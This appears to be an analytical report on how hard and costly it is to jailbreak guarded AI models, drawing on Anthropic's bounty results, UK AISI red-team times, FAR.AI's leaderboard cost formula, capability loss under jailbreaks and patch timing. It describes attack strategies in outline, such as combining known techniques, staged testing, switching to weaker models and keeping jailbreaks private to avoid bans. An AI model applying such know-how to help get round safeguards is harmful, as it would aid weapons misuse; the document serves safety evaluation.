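The absence of universal jailbreaks in 198,000 queries is even weaker evidence. Red-teamers found four in 695,000 queries against the separate classifiers. At that rate, they would find 1.1 on average in 198,000 queries, and none about 32% of the time.

The evidence is better for the general idea of checking the request and the answer together. Red-teamers found eight high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries to the three newer systems that do this, against 13 in 695,000 queries to the separate classifiers. If all the systems were equally strong, a split at least this favourable to the newer ones would occur about 4.5% of the time. The counts are very weak evidence about which of those three is best.

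All these calculations treat queries as independent, which they are not. One person may send thousands of queries to refine a single idea, and a talented participant may produce several findings. The intervals therefore understate the true uncertainty.

### The finder's hours and everyone's hours

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours in total on the production system. The person who found its one high-risk vulnerability reported 30 hours of work.

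At $150 an hour, the finder's labour would be worth $4,500, and all the participants' labour together about $260,000. The smaller figure applies to a government or criminal group that already employs someone with the right skill. It leaves out everyone who worked for 30 or 100 hours and found nothing, and probably also what the finder had learned from attacking other models. A group that doesn't know whether any of its members can do the job should expect a cost closer to the larger figure. But that figure includes the time of beginners who may never have had a realistic chance, so it overstates the cost for a well-chosen team.

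The gap between the total hours per success and the winners' own hours may be even wider for the February 2025 challenge. Participants spent about 3,700 hours in total and found one universal jailbreak. That is 925 hours for each of the four participants who passed all eight levels. Anthropic did not publish the winners' own hours, but the contest lasted only a week, so each of them probably spent far fewer than 925.

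Anthropic estimated the 1,736 hours from server logs, while the successful red-teamers reported their own discovery times. A participant might exaggerate to make a finding look more impressive, or forget time spent on failed attempts.

Anthropic points out that 30 hours is the longest minimum discovery time of the four systems. This comparison favours systems with few findings, because the fastest of many discoveries is usually much faster than the average one. Suppose that discovery times on two systems follow the same exponential distribution, a standard model for waiting times, with a mean of 30 hours. The fastest of 13 findings on one system would take 2.3 hours on average, while a single finding on the other would take 30. Anthropic does caution that, compared with the discovery rate, all its other measures are likely to depend much more on how heavily people attacked each system.

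The average times do not show steady progress either. They were 27 hours for universal attacks on the separate classifiers, 33 for high-risk attacks on the cascade and 30 for the production system. The exchange classifier's figure was much higher, at 100 hours, but it comes from a single attack. Successful attackers apparently needed about a working week in most cases, though successes may have become rarer.

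The number of queries isn't a good substitute for hours either. On the production system, participants averaged about 114 queries an hour, or one every 32 seconds. Nobody could read and think about long technical answers at that speed for 1,736 hours, so software probably sent many of the queries. A participant who automates an attack can add thousands of queries with little extra work, which lowers the vulnerability rate even though the system is no harder to break.

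### Changes between the tests

Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions in its programme before it tested the cascade and the production system. The questions differed so much in difficulty in 2024 that this alone could have changed the results considerably, though it is unclear in which direction.

It also raised the maximum prize to $35,000 and let participants earn 5% more for each answer with at least 75% of the detail that an undefended model gives. Anthropic paid more for universal attacks and less for attacks that worked on fewer questions. The bigger prizes should have encouraged people to try harder. But someone whose attack answered six questions, which is enough for a high-risk vulnerability, now had less reason to report it and more reason to keep working on it. This could explain part of the drop in the rate.

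Anthropic also stopped deducting participants' queries from a limited credit. Free queries help attackers by making it easier to try many variations, but they also encourage attempts with little chance of success, which lower the success rate per query.

Only two pairs of systems went through broadly the same programme. In the first pair, the exchange classifier's rate was less than half that of the separate classifiers, but it had two findings and they had 13, so chance would produce a gap at least this large about 25% of the time. In the second pair, the production system had one finding and the cascade had five, and chance would produce a gap at least as large as theirs about 51% of the time. The systems in each pair also guarded different models. Anthropic does not think this affected the first comparison much, because its earlier work had found that the strength of the classifiers matters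 most.

Anthropic's method of counting queries could also distort the rates. To exclude people using their free access for other purposes, it counted only queries from users whose queries the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time. This filter is sensible, but it could also exclude an unusually skilled attacker who rarely triggered a block.

Participants also got help that a criminal would not. In 2024 Anthropic told them which answers had passed and, for most of the programme, let them revise a report once. In the later programmes, participants received sample questions with the full rubrics, including the four questions Anthropic had retired. The automatic grader in the public challenge also made attackers' work easier.

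Participants also had no need to avoid detection. The count of 198,000 queries to the production system includes only participants with a refusal rate above 5%, so more than 9,900 of those queries were refused. In ordinary use, that many refusals would put the accounts behind them at risk of a ban. Both differences suggest that the hours recorded in these tests understate the time an attacker would need against a live product. The limited prizes have the opposite effect, since Anthropic acknowledges that its 2024 participants might have found stronger attacks with more incentive.

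### Developers grading their own tests

Anthropic chose the questions, wrote the rubrics with its own models, ran the graders and decided which attacks counted as universal. It also had an interest in the outcome because it wanted to release more capable models behind these classifiers. No outside body appears to have regraded the submissions.

Anthropic seems not to have picked only the flattering results. It published the four universal attacks on its older design, the successful expert attacks on the cascade and the flaws in its own grader. It also named the winners of the public challenge, who could have objected if its account was wrong. But several important decisions were matters of judgement. In February 2025, four participants got detailed answers to every question, and whether Anthropic reported one universal jailbreak or four depended on how it interpreted its own rules.

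Anthropic also words the two results differently. It says that no attack on the production system answered all eight questions at half the detail of an undefended model, and that no attack on the cascade did so at a "similar" level of detail. If Anthropic meant both phrases literally, an attack that answered every question in the cascade test at 60% of the detail would not have counted as a success, though it would have met the production system's threshold. An independent grader with access to the original submissions could quickly check whether any attack did this.

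### OpenAI's bounties

OpenAI has offered similar rewards for breaking its biology safeguards, but seems to have published no results. The *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) opened for applications on the day ChatGPT agent launched. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal prompt that got the agent to answer ten biology and chemistry questions from a fresh chat, and $10,000 to the first team that got it to answer all ten using several prompts. Only people OpenAI had vetted could take part.

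OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), which began testing that September, kept the same prizes but also required the prompt to work without triggering moderation, which made qualifying harder.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) opened in April with five questions instead of ten. It covered GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, and the top prize was again $25,000. In July, OpenAI announced that the programme would become permanent and private, starting with GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026), a universal jailbreak for either model now earns $50,000.

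The larger reward could mean that universal jailbreaks had become harder to find. It could also mean that OpenAI wanted to attract better attackers, or that a weakness in a more capable model would do more damage. To tell whether jailbreaks had become harder to find, outsiders would need to know how many people tried, how long they worked and whether anyone succeeded. Participants can't share this because they must sign non-disclosure agreements. There are good reasons to keep successful prompts secret, but Anthropic has published the number of successes and the hours spent without revealing the techniques.

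OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated the same day as the July announcement, includes no bounty result in its account of outside testing, but it describes more than a month of attacks by four private red-teaming organisations, beginning on June 3. OpenAI showed them its safety monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' decisions in real time, which an ordinary attacker would not see. The company says that before launch it mitigated everything they found, but it does not say how many universal jailbreaks that included or how long they took to find. It does report that Britain's AI Security Institute, which had similar access, often developed universal jailbreaks within hours, although these were for cybersecurity.

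## How much harder is a guarded system to break than an unguarded one?

Running the same attacks on the same model with and without classifiers is the most direct way to measure what the classifiers add. Anthropic did this twice for its 2025 research. Britain's AI Security Institute and FAR.AI have instead compared different models. Their results are closer to the choices a real attacker faces, but they make it harder to tell how much of the difference in difficulty comes from classifiers.

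### The same attacks with and without classifiers

For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic ran a random 10% of the queries red-teamers sent during the 2024 bounty programme against versions of the model with different defences. An attack counted as successful if the answer had at least half the detail of a helpful-only model's. The helpful-only model gave such an answer to about 16% of the queries, and refusal training lowered this only to about 14%. Adding an input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%.

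About 160 of every 1,000 queries worked with no defences, 140 with refusal training, 20 with the input classifier and 5 with both classifiers. Refusal training stopped roughly one in eight of the queries that worked with no defences, and the classifiers stopped about 96% of the rest. Someone picking queries at random from this collection would need about seven tries to get a harmful answer from the model with only refusal training and about 200 with both classifiers, or 28 times as many.

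A success rate of 16% looks low for a model that nobody trained to refuse. Anthropic thinks this is probably because red-teamers had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the safeguards. If someone disguises a question so thoroughly that the model answers a different, harmless one, the attack fails on any model.

This probably makes the unguarded model look stronger than it is, because the red-teamers wrote their queries to beat the classifiers. People attacking an unguarded model would have no reason to distort their questions so much and would surely succeed more than 14% of the time, as AISI's testers did in 2024. The real gap could therefore be more than 28-fold.

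The prototype, however, was too strict for ordinary use. Anthropic also ran the queries against an improved version with a false refusal rate of about 1.74%, and even fewer attacks succeeded, but the red-teamers had no chance to adapt to that version.

For the second experiment, Anthropic built its own attacks on ten questions about chemical weapons, combining known jailbreak techniques with others from its internal red-teaming. The held-out set contained 5,681 attempts, built from techniques that Anthropic had not used to vary the classifiers' training examples. Of these attempts, 86% succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with refusal training alone. Fewer than 5% succeeded with the chemical-weapons classifiers, and no single transformation got answers to all ten questions.

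Refusal training looks far weaker in this experiment, with 86% of attacks getting through instead of 14%. Most of the difference probably comes from how Anthropic selected the attacks. It discarded any synthetic attack that failed on a helpful-only model, so nearly all the remaining attacks would work unless a safeguard blocked them. Anthropic didn't filter the red-teamers' queries this way.

Anthropic also graded the synthetic attacks more leniently. An answer had to cover only a quarter of the topics in a helpful-only model's answer, including at least two harmful ones, but another model also had to confirm that the answer addressed the original question.

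Among attacks that could work at all, the two experiments gave similar results. Refusal training stopped about 12% of these attacks in the first experiment and about 14% in the second. The classifiers stopped about 96% of the remaining attacks in the first and at least 94% in the second. This is good evidence that the classifiers made most of the difference, because nothing else about the defended model needed to change.

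The second result may be slightly too favourable, since Anthropic chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in its own collection. Training the classifiers seems to have been worthwhile. Anthropic also tested three versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a classifier, given only written instructions or examples, and all three blocked fewer attacks than the trained classifiers.

Neither experiment measures an attacker's time, because both replay fixed prompts.

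### Two models released six months apart

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares how long the institute's expert red-teamers, who could adapt their attacks, needed to find universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. On the older system, they needed about 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack, which succeeded 98% of the time. On the newer one, they needed more than seven hours to develop a new attack, which succeeded 89% of the time.

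AISI describes a 40-fold increase in expert effort. At $150 an hour, the labour cost rises from $25 to more than $1,050. Any group with a suitable specialist could still afford that, but AISI expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack.

AISI does not name the systems or say whether the same company made both. It says it tested safeguards in partnership with leading AI companies, but does not say what access its testers had. If they could see the newer system's safeguards at work, or did not have to worry about bans, an outside specialist would need more than seven hours.

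It is also unclear how much of the increase came from classifiers. AISI credits several changes across the industry, including training models to reason about safety rules, real-time monitoring such as Anthropic's classifiers, and more effort to find and fix universal jailbreaks. The fixes alone could explain a large share of the increase. The testers broke the older system in 10 minutes because someone had already published an attack. If the developer had patched that attack, the testers would have had to find another, with or without classifiers. A fairer comparison would use the time needed to develop a new attack on the older system, which AISI does not report.

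The newer model's greater intelligence probably does not explain the difference. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The competition covered many kinds of misuse, so it is indirect evidence about biological misuse.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about leading AISI's red team, Davies attributes the 40-fold gain to targeted investment by companies, such as separate classifiers or additional training. He also calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". The 40-fold figure comes from one attack on each of two systems, so another team, or the same team on another day, might have got a quite different ratio.

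### Open-weight models and later tests

Differences between companies can be nearly as large as the change over time. According to Davies, some of the latest models took his team about 30 minutes to jailbreak, and others took about five hours. AISI illustrates this gap with two recent models that it attacked for the same purpose, biological misuse, so the companies' choices explain more of the gap than the models' age does. The team also got past one model's safeguards much faster on requests outside biology than on biological ones.

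AISI's experts needed about 20 minutes to develop a universal jailbreak for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and five hours for a well-defended closed one. The summary of Davies's talk gives the ratio as 15. An open-weight model is the clearest case of an unguarded system, because its user can switch off any separate classifier and remove the refusal training with little effort.

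Even so, the open-weight model took longer to jailbreak than the older closed system in the six-month comparison, and nearly as long as the weaker of the two providers' models. Keeping the weights secret does not seem to make a model much harder to jailbreak if the developer adds few safeguards.

After deploying a closed model, a company can still patch it, watch how people use it and ban accounts. The AI Security Institute warned in July 2026 that releasing the weights removes these options permanently, since people can run copies on private systems that nobody monitors.

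By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested. Its tests of OpenAI's 2026 models had the same result, this time for cybersecurity. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a technique that obtained prohibited content on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied. Experts took six hours to develop it, according to Yellow's *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*, and a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying OpenAI's fix. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also gives about six hours for OpenAI's newest chatbot, which is probably the same test.

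AISI often needed only hours to jailbreak GPT-5.6 as well, though its testers could see the safeguards' decisions. Penligent, a security vendor, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch.

These times are similar to the seven hours for biology in the earlier comparison. Specialists can still break a guarded system within about a working day. But AISI has not published a time for breaking an unguarded model from the same generation, so the 2026 tests do not show how much time the classifiers added.

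### The same attacks on four companies' models

FAR.AI avoided one weakness of AISI's comparisons by running the same set of attacks on every model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. FAR.AI ran the tests in the weeks beginning June 29 and July 13, 2026.

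The attacks combined building blocks from a set of 67, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online communities. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program chose 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The attacks targeted 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber.

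Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues tested the attacks in stages. Each attack first had to work on at least half of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others. They ran the attacks that passed both stages on all 72 requests, and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak for that domain if it worked on at least 54 (75%). This threshold is lower than the ten out of ten required in Anthropic's 2024 bounty, but the larger number of requests makes a lucky result less likely.

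Of the 1,000 random attacks, 63 were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the red-teamer's 500 attacks, 385 worked on Grok, 231 on Gemini and none on the other two. Experience therefore raised the share of successful attacks from 6.3% to 77% on Grok and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini. None of the 1,500 attacks worked on the older Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either.

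This comparison was between companies, so it does not isolate the effect of classifiers. But Timm and colleagues also sent each system the harmful requests without a jailbreak and recorded how often the system rejected them before the model began to answer. Such a rejection suggests a separate filter, because a model trained to refuse has to write its refusal.

The table shows these rejection rates, averaged over FAR.AI's two sets of requests, and the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is over $14,200 in every domain.

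| Domain | Grok 4.5: cost | Grok 4.5: rejected | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro: rejected | GPT-5.6 Sol: rejected | Claude Fable 5: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | 39% | $307 | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Biological | over $14,200 | 82% | over $14,200 | 99% | 90% | 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | 6% | $393 | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| Explosives | $164 | 0% | $316 | 0% | 8% | 100% |
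| Cyber | $206 | 0% | $581 | 0% | 88% | 100% |

Biology is the only domain in which all four systems rejected most requests in advance, and the only one in which no attack was a universal jailbreak for any of them. The contrast is sharpest for Gemini, which rejected almost every biological request but almost nothing else, and broke in the other four domains. Since the model and the attacks were the same, this is fairly close to testing the model with and without a filter.

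The pattern has exceptions. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected hardly any chemical requests before it began writing, yet no universal jailbreak worked on it in that domain. Either its refusal training or checks that run while the model is writing must have stopped those attacks. Grok rejected 39% of chemical requests, but chemistry was still its cheapest domain to break. Its filter let most undisguised requests through, so it was unlikely to stop many disguised ones.

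The automatic grading also makes the biology result less certain. Timm and colleagues checked it against human judgements of 600 answers. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers but missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks overall and 33% of those in biology. If those misses were random, even a technique that always worked would score only about 67% in biology, below the 75% threshold.

The misses are probably not random, because the same grading yielded ten universal biological jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3, all among the red-teamer's attacks. It yielded none for Grok 4.5, so the improvement on Grok is probably real, but some techniques that worked in biology may have gone uncounted.

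### How FAR.AI calculated the cost

FAR.AI publishes two kinds of dollar figure. For the headline results, Timm and colleagues divided their spending on random attacks by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. This gives about $58 per jailbreak for Grok and $278 for Gemini, which implies total spending of about $3,700 and $5,000.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, however, and some of the 63 for Grok may be small variations on a single idea. The appendix therefore estimates what an attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak and confirm that it is reliable. The attacker takes techniques from the pool in random order, tries each on eight requests, and gives a longer test to those that work on at least half. In slightly simplified notation, the expected cost is:

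cost = *c* × [8 + *s* × (103 − 8)] × (*N* ÷ *W*) × *R*

Here *c* is the average price of one attempt, *s* is the average chance that a technique passes the first eight, and *N* is the number of techniques in the pool. *W* is the sum of every technique's chance of passing both tests, which is roughly the number of universal jailbreaks in the pool. *R* corrects for near-duplicates. It is 1 if the successful techniques are all different and rises as they become more alike.

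The number 103 comes from a standard sample-size calculation. With 103 requests, an attacker has an 80% chance of recognising a technique that works 85% of the time, and at most a 5% chance of accepting one that works only 75% of the time.

Suppose an attempt costs four cents and one technique in ten passes the first test. Each technique then takes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts, which cost 70 cents. If a pool of 1,000 techniques contains the equivalent of 20 universal jailbreaks, the attacker tries about 50 techniques before finding one and spends $35. If the successful techniques overlap so much that *R* is 2, the estimate doubles to $70.

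The quick first test saves a lot of money. If an attacker skips it and runs the full test on every technique, the estimated cost rises to $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini, excluding biology.

The method of calculating cost can also reverse the ranking of domains. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a cost of $24 for cyber on Grok and calls it the model's weakest domain. The appendix formula puts the same domain at $206, the most expensive of the four that broke. The lower figure is an average over all the cyber jailbreaks found, many of which may have been near-duplicates or barely good enough. Differences of this size between domains therefore mean little. The ranking of companies is more reliable, because it stayed the same under all the settings Timm and colleagues tried.

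These figures exclude labour and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, building blocks for some of the successful attacks take about fifteen minutes to find online. But Timm and colleagues had to adapt these, because developers patch widely circulated prompts. A specialist who spent one eight-hour day on such tools would cost $1,200 at $150 an hour, about 20 times the headline figure for Grok.

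### Why zero successes give a floor

When no attack succeeds, *W* is close to zero and the formula gives an unlimited cost. Timm and colleagues then replace *W* with about 3, using a statistical shortcut known as the rule of three. Suppose a fraction *p* of all possible combinations would work on a model. The chance that 1,000 random ones all fail is

(1 − *p*)^1000

The chance that a test of 1,000 combinations finds none that work is 5% when *p*, the share that work, is about 0.003, or three in 1,000. The test would very probably have found a working combination if they were more common than that, but it could easily have missed them if they were rarer.

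If a fraction *p* of combinations work, an attacker trying them at random needs 1 ÷ *p* tries on average. If three in 1,000 work, that is about 333 tries, which would cost $14,200 if each try cost $42.60. If three in 100,000 work, the same search would cost $1.42 million. If none work, the search would never succeed, whatever the budget. Zero successes in 1,000 tries are compatible with all three cases, so $14,200 is only the lowest plausible average cost. An individual attacker could get lucky and spend less.

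The floor is also the same for every model and domain without a finding, although the price of an attempt surely differs between models. It therefore looks like a common cut-off that can't be used to compare Claude Fable 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

FAR.AI says that the cost of breaking the models varied by more than a hundredfold, but the size of the gap depends on how the costs are calculated. The minimum cost for the guarded system is about 245 times Grok's headline cost of $58, which Timm and colleagues calculated differently. Applying the appendix formula to both systems gives a gap of 69 to 139 times for Grok and 24 to 46 times for Gemini. For an attacker who skips the quick test, the gap falls to 15 to 20 times for Grok and 2 to 7 times for Gemini.

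The raw counts from the random search also suggest a smaller minimum gap. Grok's 63 universal jailbreaks in 1,000 are 21 times the highest plausible rate for the two models where the search found none, and Gemini's 18 are six times that rate. The gap is larger for the red-teamer's attacks. No successes in 500 implies a rate of at most about 0.6%, if the attacks count as a random sample, and Grok's rate was nearly 130 times that. The true gaps could be much larger.

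### Attackers who adapt

The floor applies only to someone who draws attacks from FAR.AI's pool. Timm and colleagues left out all methods that repeatedly adjust an attack based on the target's responses. These methods cost more to run, but the researchers say they can be particularly effective against the best-defended systems, where fixed attacks stop making progress. Leaving them out therefore favours Claude and GPT. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced that an automated attack could produce universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems.

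FAR.AI's and AISI's results for GPT-5.5 show how much the method can matter. None of FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks was a universal jailbreak in any domain, but AISI's experts had already found one for cyber in six hours. OpenAI tried to fix that weakness before FAR.AI's test, so the model may have been harder to break by then. Still, six hours at $150 an hour is $900, about a sixteenth of the supposed minimum cost.

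Developers can also run large automated searches and fix what they find. OpenAI spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 Nvidia A100 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that comes to more than $1 million, or over 70 times the floor. After a search on that scale, probably few fixed combinations of known techniques still worked. FAR.AI's test is better at identifying systems that a low-effort attacker could break than at measuring the strength of those that pass.

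### Switching to the weakest model

An attacker who fails on one model can move to another. FAR.AI therefore argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that security across the industry depends on the weakest frontier models people can access. It estimates that someone looking for help with chemical weapons could cut the cost of the search from over $14,200 to about $102 by switching from Claude to Grok.

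In biology, switching among the four models would not have helped the attacker in this test. An older version might still be an option if the developer keeps it available, since Grok 4.3 had biological jailbreaks that no longer appeared in Grok 4.5. Open-weight models are another option, requiring about 20 minutes of expert work in AISI's test.

How much an attacker gains by switching to the less guarded model also depends on what that model can do. If both models could help equally well with a task, the attacker can use the one that is easier to break, and the other company's classifiers add little to the effort required. Those classifiers still matter if only the better-guarded model is capable enough. FAR.AI did not check whether the answers were accurate, so its results can't show how often an attacker would get worse help by switching.

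In December 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) cited outside estimates that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. It argued that good defences on the most capable models can delay when a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available, giving others time to prepare. By that argument, classifiers on a leading model delay that by a few months, or less if a rival releases an equally capable model without them.

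## What is a jailbreak worth once someone has found it?

The hours that red-teamers record measure only the effort of finding a jailbreak. The effort needed to misuse the model also depends on how good the answers are and how many people share the technique.

### How much capability does a jailbroken model lose?

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic measured how much two attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science test. Both attacks were of a kind that had got past Anthropic's older, separate classifiers. The model got 74.2% of the questions right without an attack, 32.3% under the first attack and 49% under the second. Random guessing would get about 25%, because each question has four options. Counting only accuracy above that level, the first attack removed about 85% of the model's accuracy and the second about half.

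These results seem to support the reassuring idea that the prompts needed to get past classifiers also make the model's answers worse. But the two attacks reduced answer quality by very different amounts, so Anthropic thought attackers could probably develop others that reduced it less.

A larger Anthropic study four months later supports that caution. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. They ran Opus 4.6 at standard settings and again with maximum thinking before each answer. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked live safeguards, and the rest from academic papers.

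The models answered harmless multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks. One was GPQA Diamond, and the other four covered biology, from recalling facts to planning DNA-cloning experiments. Zhu and colleagues measured the relative loss:

loss = 1 − *A*(jailbroken) ÷ *A*(normal)

*A* is the share of questions the model gets right. A model that falls from 80% to 60% has lost 25% of its accuracy. For every jailbreak and benchmark, the researchers tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best score, because an attacker would look for the wording that worked best. They chose the normal score the same way.

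The table gives the GPQA scores and the average loss over all five benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues report the first and last averages, and the other four are calculated from their accuracy figures.

| Model | GPQA Diamond, normal | GPQA Diamond, average over jailbreaks | Average loss, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 70.2% | 51.4% | 24% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 19% |
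| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 12% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9% | 70.9% | 11% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4% | 87.3% | 7.7% |

Stronger models lost less performance when jailbroken. Many of the jailbreaks disguise the question, and weaker models often failed to decipher it, so they never got to reason about it. Jailbreaks that added more text to the prompt also tended to reduce performance more.

Most of the 7.7% average loss comes from one benchmark, the cloning questions, where Opus 4.6's score with maximum thinking fell from 97.0% to 73.2%, a relative loss of about 25%. On the other four benchmarks, it lost between nothing and about 6%, for an average of about 3.5%.

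Performance generally fell more on questions that require reasoning than on questions that require recall. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on the biology benchmark that depends least on reasoning. Zhu and colleagues call this pattern suggestive because they had only five benchmarks, which also differed in other ways.

Jailbreaks may reduce performance even more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 worked through open-ended biology tasks, using tools and delegating parts of the work to other copies of itself. Its average score without a jailbreak was 58.6%. Nine jailbreaks cut this by 40% on average, with individual reductions ranging from less than 2% to about 76%. The researchers adapted the jailbreaks to this setting themselves and expect that a more sophisticated attacker might preserve more of the model's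 ability. But the agent also did between a quarter and three-quarters of its work without disguising it, and a live monitor would have flagged that work.

One reason to expect larger losses on long tasks is that errors compound. Suppose a project depends on ten independent questions as hard as those in GPQA Diamond. At 92.4% accuracy per question, Opus 4.6 would get all ten right about 45% of the time. At 87.3%, it would do so about 26% of the time. In relative terms, the chance of getting all ten right falls by more than 40% when accuracy per question falls by less than 6%.

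An expert reading the answers would catch some of these errors, but a beginner might not notice any until the work failed. Under Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, a technique scores lower if only some of its outputs work and an expert has to pick them out, because the attacker is still supplying the judgement the model was supposed to provide.

Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases, the structured arguments developers make that a model is safe enough to deploy, should not rely on jailbreaks making the model's answers worse. Their evidence justifies this for single questions to the strongest models. Jailbreaks may still hurt a model's performance on long projects, but the evidence for this is one preliminary test of nine jailbreaks, and the protection will probably shrink as models improve.

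The study's limits could bias its results in either direction. It covers only Claude models, and it assumes that losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones. The models also chose from listed answers, whereas someone working on a weapon would need the model to write out a procedure.

Most of the 28 jailbreaks don't defeat Anthropic's current classifiers, so the averages mainly describe techniques that would no longer work. Zhu and colleagues checked this with 25 harmful biology requests. Among the human-written jailbreaks that often got through, some reduced the model's capability by about a third, and one reduced it by only 10% to 14%. Classifiers therefore seem to push people towards techniques that reduce capability more, though not reliably.

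A jailbreak's value also depends on what other models the attacker can use. On GPQA Diamond, Opus 4.5 averaged 68.5% when jailbroken, less than the 74.2% that Sonnet 4.5 scored normally. Someone who already had an unguarded model as good as Sonnet 4.5 would gain nothing on such questions from an average jailbreak of Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking beat the normal Sonnet 4.5 on all five benchmarks even when jailbroken.

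### Sharing the cost of discovery

Suppose a specialist spends 100 hours finding a universal jailbreak, at $100 an hour. The discovery costs $10,000 per user if only the specialist uses it, and an average of $10 per user if 1,000 people use it before the developer blocks it. Unless the specialist sells the technique, the specialist bears the whole cost and the other 999 users copy it for free.

Each user also has costs of their own:

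cost per user = *D* ÷ (*r* × *T*) + *u*

The average cost per user is *D*/(*rT*) + *u*, where *D* is the cost of discovery, *r* is the number of new users per day and *T* is the number of days before the developer blocks the technique. The term *u* covers each user's own time, usage fees and accounts. If discovery costs $10,000 and the technique gains 50 new users a day for 20 days, each user's share of *D* is $10. If the developer blocks the technique after two days, only 100 people get to use it and the share rises to $100.

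That increase would deter few people. If each user needs three hours to get the technique working, *u* is at least $300 at the same hourly rate, far more than each user's share of *D* in either case. A fast patch helps more by cutting the number of users from 1,000 to 100 and giving each of them less time.

How long a jailbreak lasts matters most to attackers with long projects. Suppose a project needs ten weeks of help from the model. If the jailbreak lasts ten weeks, the attacker has to find only one, for $10,000. If the developer blocks each technique after two weeks, the attacker needs five, for $50,000. A lone specialist working 40 hours a week would take two and a half weeks to find each replacement, which is longer than the replacement would last. These figures assume that every new technique is as hard to find as the first. If a patch is narrow, a small variation might still work,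 and the attacker could find it in an afternoon.

Bans and monitoring act against individual users even while the jailbreak itself still works. Suppose each day of use carries a 5% chance of a ban. The chance of keeping an account for *n* days is then 0.95^*n*, which is about 21% for 30 days and 3% for ten weeks. Someone with a single question would probably get an answer before being banned, but someone with a ten-week project would almost certainly lose at least one account. That could end the project if the developer checks identities, but it would only be a nuisance if opening a new account takes five minutes.

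Bans also limit how long an attacker can keep trying. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the safety company Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. iAfrica gives no figures, so it is unclear how much a limit on attempts would help.

Sharing a jailbreak widely makes it cheaper per person, but it probably also stops working sooner, because more users create more suspicious conversations for the developer to find and anyone can report a public post. Five people who kept the technique to themselves would pay $2,000 each and might be able to use it for months. The $10 jailbreak is therefore more likely to attract people with short, opportunistic requests, while a well-organised group with a long project would have good reason to pay more and keep the technique secret.

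### How fast do developers patch?

There is little published evidence on what a jailbreak is worth once someone has found it. The one case with clear dates comes from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). After Amazon researchers reported a way around the model's cyber safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic announced the classifier on June 30, 18 days after the report led to the model's suspension.

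Eighteen days is a poor estimate of how long a patch usually takes. Amazon's report came before the suspension, so the whole process took longer than 18 days, though the classifier may have been ready before Anthropic announced it. The model was also offline for everyone, so no attacker could use the bypass in the meantime, and Anthropic had strong reasons to hurry. The 99% figure applies only to the technique in the report. The new classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

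Anthropic has since promised to respond faster to the worst cases. It said it was creating a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It also said it would start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe class. It did not set a deadline for finishing a fix.

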